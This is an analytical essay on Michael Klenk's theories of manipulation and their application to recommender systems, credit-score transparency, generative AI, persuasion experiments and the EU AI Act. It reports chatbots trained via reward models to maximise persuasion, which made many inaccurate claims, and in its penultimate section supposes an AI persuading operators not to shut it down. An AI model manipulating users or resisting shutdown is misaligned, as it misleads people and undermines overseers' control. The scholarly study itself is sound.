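In his own chapter, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk focuses on the targets of manipulation rather than the manipulators. He proposes that a person's behaviour, which includes beliefs, desires and emotions as well as actions, is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant way.

His main example is Shakespeare's *Othello*. Iago plants a handkerchief to make Othello believe that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Iago doesn't care whether Othello sees any real reasons, only whether the plan works. Klenk thinks this violates a norm that protects Othello, and that the violation explains Othello's belief, his rage and the killing. He then varies the story:

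- Suppose Desdemona really has been unfaithful. Othello's belief is now true, but he could still complain about how he came to hold it. So what makes a belief manipulated is its origin, not its content.
- Suppose Iago is honest, and Othello forms the same false belief because of a bad dream. This is tragic, but nobody has manipulated him. Klenk concludes that there must be an injustice.
- Suppose Iago is a cyborg. This seems to make no difference to what is wrong with Othello's belief.

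It is hard to see an injustice in every case of flirting, sulking or experimenting on willing volunteers. Klenk replies that an injustice can be trivial and that the influence may be acceptable overall. But he says Iago does not manipulate Othello by tricking him into defending the wrong side of a chessboard, because chess has no rule that players must show each other their reasons.

Klenk finds support in David Enoch's work on adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their desires to what they can get. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman who spent years in an abusive marriage and came to see abuse as a normal part of a woman's life. Vasanti's preferences may fit together well, and she may endorse them on reflection, so it is hard to find what is wrong with them in her state of mind alone. Enoch says the problem is that an injustice caused them. Klenk extends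 this explanation to beliefs and emotions, and says that Enoch has really described manipulation. But one can accept Enoch's explanation and still think that Vasanti's husband oppressed her without manipulating her.

Klenk also argues from an unpublished experiment with Xun Liu and Hancock, in which participants agreed that stories like Othello's involved manipulation but disagreed about whether the victims were deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. He thinks humans evolved to be good at recognising manipulation, so they are unlikely to be badly wrong about what it is. Their answers would be compatible if they were all responding to injustice. But injustice was not among the four descriptions, and someone who thinks manipulation is always a loss of autonomy could explain the answers in the same way.

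The account applies to technology because an injustice can occur without a culprit. Klenk uses Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, which wrongs people as knowers. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, for example, women lacked a shared way to understand what was happening to them, though no single person was responsible. Klenk adds that an object's affordances can also be unjust. A recommender system can make false beliefs more likely, and if people are entitled to the truth, this wrongs them. The system can then leave them with manipulated beliefs even if it has no intentions and is not itself manipulative. Klenk accepts that nobody may be to blame, but thinks people still have a responsibility to prevent such cases.

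### Which injustices count

Suppose a robber threatens a woman at knifepoint. The robbery is an injustice and explains her fear, but her fear doesn't seem manipulated. Klenk distinguishes coercion from manipulation, so he needs the word "relevant" to exclude her case.

Klenk explains the word with an example from Enoch. Kidnappers lock a woman in a cellar that contains little except a piano, and she comes to love playing it. Her love of the piano isn't manipulated, he says, because it would have developed in similar circumstances without the injustice, for instance if she had been snowed in with a piano.

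This test doesn't separate the robbery victim from Othello. She would have been just as afraid of an escaped tiger, so her fear could have arisen without an injustice. Othello would also have been just as jealous if the handkerchief had turned up by accident, and the story of the bad dream shows that he could have formed the same belief without being wronged. If we instead remove only the wrong and keep everything else the same, both Othello's jealousy and the victim's fear disappear. So does a bystander's belief that a robbery took place, even though that belief is a sound response to the evidence.

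Klenk could require that the injustice wrong people in how they come to believe, feel or want something. Iago wrongs Othello in this way, while the robber mainly violates the woman's right to safety. This requirement would also exclude Klenk's least convincing example, Langdon Winner's description of underpasses built so low that they kept some groups of people from reaching the beach. Klenk says the underpasses manipulated these people, but "blocked" is a more natural word. However, Klenk would then have to say what people are entitled to as thinkers. In the chapter he only supposes that they are entitled to the truth.

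The account also fits poorly with his 2021 claim that manipulation is morally neutral. He can say that acting manipulatively is neutral but manipulated behaviour always involves a wrong. However, the chapter also describes manipulative influence itself as an injustice, even in harmless flirting. That is closer to his 2020 view that the concept is "slightly moralised" because manipulation is worse than persuasion, all else being equal. He would do better to extend what he says about chess. Iago acts manipulatively on the chessboard, because his trick meets the 2021 definition. But he does Othello no wrong, so Othello's mistake isn't manipulated. Parents who permissibly steer a small child would also manipulate without wronging the child.

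### Publishing how credit scores work

Klenk focused again on the influencer in a dispute about algorithmic transparency, which means disclosing what information an automated system uses and how it reaches decisions. People usually see this as a protection against hidden influence. Hao Wang argued in *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) that it can also be a way to manipulate people. When a company publishes how it calculates credit scores, it tells borrowers how to behave to get a good one. It also presents these standards as scientific, so borrowers may adopt them without asking whose interests they serve. Wang draws on Michel Foucault's idea of disciplinary power, which works by getting people to regulate themselves.

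In *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation* (2023), Klenk agreed with Wang that transparency can be manipulative but rejected Wang's view that manipulators exploit their victims' vulnerabilities. Klenk argued instead that disclosure is manipulative when the company is indifferent to whether the information reveals reasons to people. Suppose a lender announces that regular borrowing improves a credit score. If the lender chose this message only because the message leads people to take out more loans, it manipulates even careful borrowers with no particular weakness. A lender that publishes its formula only to comply with the law doesn't manipulate anyone, because it isn't trying to influence borrowers.

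Klenk's view explains these cases well, but it leaves out part of what worries Wang. A lender might sincerely believe in its formula and publish it to help people make better decisions. On Klenk's account this isn't manipulation, but borrowers may still organise their lives around standards they had no part in setting.

In *Algorithmic Transparency, Manipulation, and Two Concepts of Liberty* (2024), Ulrik Franke uses Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, or freedom from interference, and positive liberty, the ability to live as one's higher or more rational self would choose. Franke thinks that concern about manipulative transparency is associated with positive liberty. This worries him because Berlin warned that governments can use this ideal to justify forcing people to do what they supposedly "really" want.

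In his 2024 reply, Klenk shares the concern about illegitimate moralising but denies that it applies to his view. He adds that Franke's worry may be too broad, because it would also apply to much of AI ethics. Klenk's view does seem to avoid the main danger, since calling a lender indifferent criticises how it chose its message without telling borrowers how to live.

The danger could return if a government enforced the view. Klenk holds that people's reasons can differ from what they currently want, so an official who had to judge whether a message revealed borrowers' reasons might decide what was good for them. An official who checked only whether the lender had tried to inform borrowers would not have to make that judgment.

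## Generative AI, regulation and experiments, 2024 to 2026

A chatbot writes new messages for each user, and nobody can check them all in advance, so engineers have to decide beforehand what kind of influence to prevent. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) argues that what they build will depend on how they define manipulation.

### The 2024 research agenda

Klenk starts from design for values, a method that turns a value, here the absence of manipulation, into technical requirements through conceptual, empirical and design stages. He compares definitions to searchlights, which light up some cases and leave others in the dark. A team that thinks manipulation must be hidden might label everything a chatbot writes. If the team thinks manipulation can also be open social pressure, it would have to change the messages themselves, because a label doesn't stop a message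 from making someone feel guilty.

He distinguishes two standards for choosing a definition. By the narrow standard, a good definition covers all cases of manipulation and nothing else. By the broad standard, its moral and practical effects matter too, such as whether engineers can apply it. He doesn't settle how to weigh these, and instead sets out questions for each stage:

- **Conceptual:** How can we recognise manipulation, how can we make a system avoid it, and when and why is it wrong?
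- **Empirical:** What do users and other affected people count as manipulation, do they object to it, and should their answers change the definition?
- **Design:** Can training on human feedback settle what manipulation is, and which definitions can engineers put into practice?

Klenk doesn't think public opinion alone can decide what counts as manipulation. A chatbot might convince its users that covert influence is legitimate, and he thinks designers shouldn't then change their definition to match.

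### A health assistant that shames its user

Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells them, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." He doesn't apply each definition to this message, but whether it counts as manipulation depends on the definition used. It is hard to classify as manipulation under the hidden-influence view because the user can see the shaming, though not how the assistant chose it.

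Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses rationality, which Klenk takes to mean conscious deliberation. He treats appeals to emotion as a typical way of doing this, so on this view the message would be manipulative because it works through shame. He objects that the criterion misses peer pressure and charm, and wrongly includes testimony, since people often believe a trustworthy source without deliberating. But his reading makes the criterion easy to refute. Shame can be part of thinking clearly about a broken promise, and Klenk says elsewhere that displays of emotion can reveal reasons. A defender could say that the message bypasses rationality only if the shame is out of proportion to the meal. Klenk says that more elaborate readings have similar problems, but he doesn't go through them.

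In 2021, Zachary Kenton and colleagues combined several criteria, counting influence as manipulative if it bypasses rationality, tricks people or puts them under pressure. The health message probably counts as pressure. Klenk objects that such a list has the false positives of every item on it and doesn't explain what the items have in common. It also groups problems that need different remedies, since a disclaimer may deal with hidden influence but not with pressure. Engineers may not mind this, since a fire code can list many hazards without a theory of what unites them, and Kenton and colleagues wanted a wide definition for the sake of safety. Klenk accepts that lists do better by the broad standard.

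On Noggle's trickery account, influence is manipulative if the influencer intends to make someone go wrong in what they believe, want or feel. The health message is manipulative, then, if someone meant users to feel more ashamed than they should. Klenk thinks the account works well for fraud, but not for automated tests that compare versions of a web page and keep the most effective one. The owner may intend only to increase sales and still end up with a design that misleads customers. The account also fails if an AI system manipulates people but has no intentions. Noggle could answer by moving from intentions to functions, as Klenk did. If a test keeps a message because it makes people ashamed for no good reason, causing that mistake is arguably the message's function.

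On Klenk's indifference view, whether the assistant manipulates depends on why the message was chosen, not just its wording. If the company tried hundreds of messages and kept this one because it led users to order fewer takeaways, the message is manipulative, even if users eat better as a result. The same message would be tactless but not manipulative if the assistant chose it to help a diabetic user see why the meal was dangerous.

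### Detecting indifference

Klenk admits that designers and regulators can't directly observe why a system chose its words. He suggests comparing what it wrote with what it would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons, and treating a difference as a sign of indifference. The comparison would need a second system that reliably reveals reasons, and anyone who had one could use it instead. A difference would also prove little, because there are many honest ways to explain something, and a match wouldn't rule out indifference, as the case of the vote-seeking politician shows.

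Klenk also worries that every generative system may turn out to be manipulative. He likens these systems to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "bullshitter", who speaks without caring what is true, and he counts covering them as a chief advantage of his view. But such a system is as indifferent to reasons when it gives the correct dose of a medicine as when it flatters a customer. Klenk accepts that a definition covering both would not help to separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. He could reply that manipulation also requires influence aimed at some effect, which a system that merely continues a text lacks. This would not exempt a chatbot that its developers have trained to please users.

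Developers often train models on human feedback, in which people rate sample outputs and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Klenk doubts that this could reliably remove manipulation, because people have a poor record of spotting it and their judgments often differ from philosophers' definitions. He also doubts that a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, could do so, because the same words, such as "You promised to give it to me!", can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

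As with the Headspace notifications, even excellent raters couldn't apply Klenk's definition from the text alone. Developers are better able to apply it because they know what they rewarded in training. Ratings are still useful, since raters can recognise many cruel or threatening messages, and it is worth having fewer of these whether or not we call them manipulative.

### Tarsney's alternative

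In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Christian Tarsney (2024) calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice away from what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. This definition does not depend on how a system chose its words. Under semi-ideal conditions, a person has seen all the relevant public information and has had enough time to think, but need not reason well. Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could roughly create them and ask people what they endorse, instead of deciding for them what is rational or good.

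He looks at effects because philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions, and because a system that persuades voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous whatever happens inside it. Like Klenk, he thinks manipulation need not be hidden. He wants stricter standards for AI than for people, partly because people have learned to discount ordinary salesmanship, while AI can produce persuasive messages on a much larger scale.

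Suppose the health assistant's remark leads a user to choose soup instead of a burger, and she would endorse this choice after studying the evidence. If the company chose the remark only because shame works, it is manipulative by Klenk's definition but not by Tarsney's. An assistant that sincerely tries to explain the evidence but tends to confuse people into worse choices is manipulative by Tarsney's definition, but not by Klenk's 2024 wording.

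Tarsney's definition is better for identifying systems that lead people astray. But the user could still complain that the assistant humiliated her into a choice she might have made for good reasons. Tarsney wants to rule out paternalism by AI, such as exaggerating the health benefits of exercise. His separate definition of deception covers this case, because the exaggeration moves people's beliefs away from those they would endorse with full information. Shame need not change any belief in this way, so neither definition covers the humiliating remark.

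Neither view is easy to apply. Tarsney estimates that testing even one model directly would take thousands of hours of human work. He therefore proposes "defensive systems" (AI programs that add context to misleading output) and rules requiring AI-generated content to carry a record of the prompt behind it. Such records would also help to apply Klenk's definition, because a prompt whose only instruction is to get as many subscriptions as possible is evidence of why the system produced the text it did.

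### Training chatbots to persuade

Some of Klenk's 2024 assumptions about chatbots are now out of date. He wrote that applications such as ChatGPT could not yet adjust their output to pursue goals other than predicting text. This was already doubtful, because developers were training chatbots on human ratings, a method he describes in the same article. He also treated systems optimised for influence as a future possibility, but researchers had built and tested them by May 2025.

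Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Participants discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

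To train for persuasion, they used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a reward model, in this case a program that predicted how much a reply would change the user's mind. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is nearly a pure case of what Klenk describes, because the system selected its replies for their effect alone.

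The table compares this method with other changes the researchers tested. The figures are differences in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model selects replies (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training to imitate persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
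| Instruction to use invented information (largest Llama model) | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. Chatbots with this combination made 22.1 factual claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. The most persuasive chatbots therefore made roughly six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average chatbot.

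False claims were probably a by-product of persuasion, not its cause, since telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. This fits Klenk's idea of indifference better than trickery. The reward model neither rewarded nor penalized false claims.

The results also complicate Klenk's worry that trying to be effective leads away from rational persuasion. The most effective instruction was to give facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to individual users, which Klenk had expected future systems to do automatically, added only 0.43 points. The chatbots resemble the politician in Klenk's example who argues well only because it wins votes. But a chatbot can make only accurate claims and still fail to reveal the reasons people have by leaving out everything on the other side,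 which the accuracy ratings would not detect.

The participants were paid volunteers, and it is unclear how many people would choose to have such long political discussions with a chatbot. But a month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original change. Chatbots have since become better at persuasion than the best human debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with elite competitors, including four world champions.

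### Emotional wording and bad arguments

Klenk also co-authored a study of another kind of influence, *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2026. The study started with 200 short arguments containing common fallacies, such as attacking a person instead of their claim. Four language models then rewrote these to be more emotional, producing 800 versions that used loaded words, vivid images or personal stories. In one example, a model changed "people who don't like K-pop are racist" to "people who hate K-pop are racist".

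Three people judged each of the 1,000 arguments. They named any fallacy they saw and the emotion they felt most strongly, and rated how convincing the argument was. On a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and wrongly named fallacies, they scored 0.563 for the originals and about 0.48 for the emotional versions, a relative drop of 14.5%. The share of arguments they recognised as fallacious at all fell from about 91% to 86%. But they rated the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing on average.

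These results give some support to Klenk's doubts about human raters, since a few changed words can make a bad argument harder to diagnose. They don't show that emotion in general harms reasoning, since people who reported enjoyment scored 0.528, compared with 0.337 for sadness and 0.283 for fear. These differences are only correlations, because the researchers didn't control what people felt and the models often failed to convey the intended emotion. Chen and colleagues also reject the common practice of calling any emotional appeal a fallacy, since fear, for example, is justified if the house is burning.

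All the original arguments were fallacious, so the results don't show whether people became worse at telling good arguments from bad ones or just less inclined to call any argument bad. In an earlier check, language models changed the underlying reasoning in about one in ten cases. The researchers then chose the models and methods that preserved it best, but altered arguments could still explain some of the drop. The study also measured only how the wording affected readers, which isn't enough to determine whether the wording is manipulative in Klenk's sense.

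### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulation by AI. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently than they otherwise would.
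4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative". According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the phrase covers techniques designed to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, or that "objectively aim" to do so. No human needs to intend this, because a system might learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because they earn it better human ratings. The ban can also cover influence that people notice but can't resist.

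The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies, even if the provider meant well, when some users are likely to follow this advice and be seriously injured and the provider hasn't taken suitable precautions. Klenk's health assistant would probably escape the ban if its remark caused only brief embarrassment, but the ban might apply if the assistant pushed vulnerable users towards dangerous dieting.

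The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. About a year after the ban took effect, authorities had not announced any enforcement of the Act's prohibitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), the Act has also prohibited AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material, since 2 December 2026.

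Klenk has said fairly little about what the law should be. In his 2024 article, he cites the then forthcoming Act as a reason to study manipulation and says that regulation gives companies a practical motive to avoid it. He prefers rules for manipulators to campaigns that teach potential victims to be more alert. He adds that calling a system manipulative could have good effects if the label leads to public scrutiny or regulation, but only if such effects are a legitimate reason for choosing a definition. He expressly leaves aside how to regulate AI and doesn't ask lawmakers to adopt his view.

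If they did, the law would be quite different. Regulators would examine how a company selected its messages and what it rewarded in training, and they could find manipulation even where nobody suffered significant harm. Klenk thinks manipulation is sometimes permissible, so they would still need a separate test for which cases to prohibit. The Act's harm condition partly serves as that test.

### Experiencing machines as people

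A chatbot's influence may also depend on whom people feel they are talking to. Klenk's (2025) encyclopedia chapter *The Ethics of Generative AI* opens with a woman confiding in an old friend, a chatbot that has comforted her through a job loss. Klenk says that generative AI invites people to experience its output as if a person had produced it, an affordance he calls "experience-as-real". People can respond this way without believing that the system is conscious.

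He uses this idea to connect several ethical problems. People may tell a sympathetic chatbot things they would otherwise keep private, or defer to its apparent judgment. Some grieve when an update changes its personality. Klenk also warns that routinely relying on persuasive systems may weaken people's own judgment. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. This fits his concern, although the conversations may have worked better because the chatbot could answer objections.

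Klenk sets aside policy and existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. He explains that debates about existential risk concern systems that become radically unlike humans, whereas he is writing about technology that people experience as human-like. The two subjects overlap more than this suggests. As Tarsney points out, a dangerous AI system might persuade its operators to connect it to the internet or not to shut it down. Seeming human could help it do so.

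Klenk's CareNow project, which runs from 2026 to 2031, develops an idea of deliberative care. His work on manipulation describes what goes wrong when someone trying to influence people is indifferent to their reasons, and an account of how to care about people's deliberation would be a natural counterpart to it.
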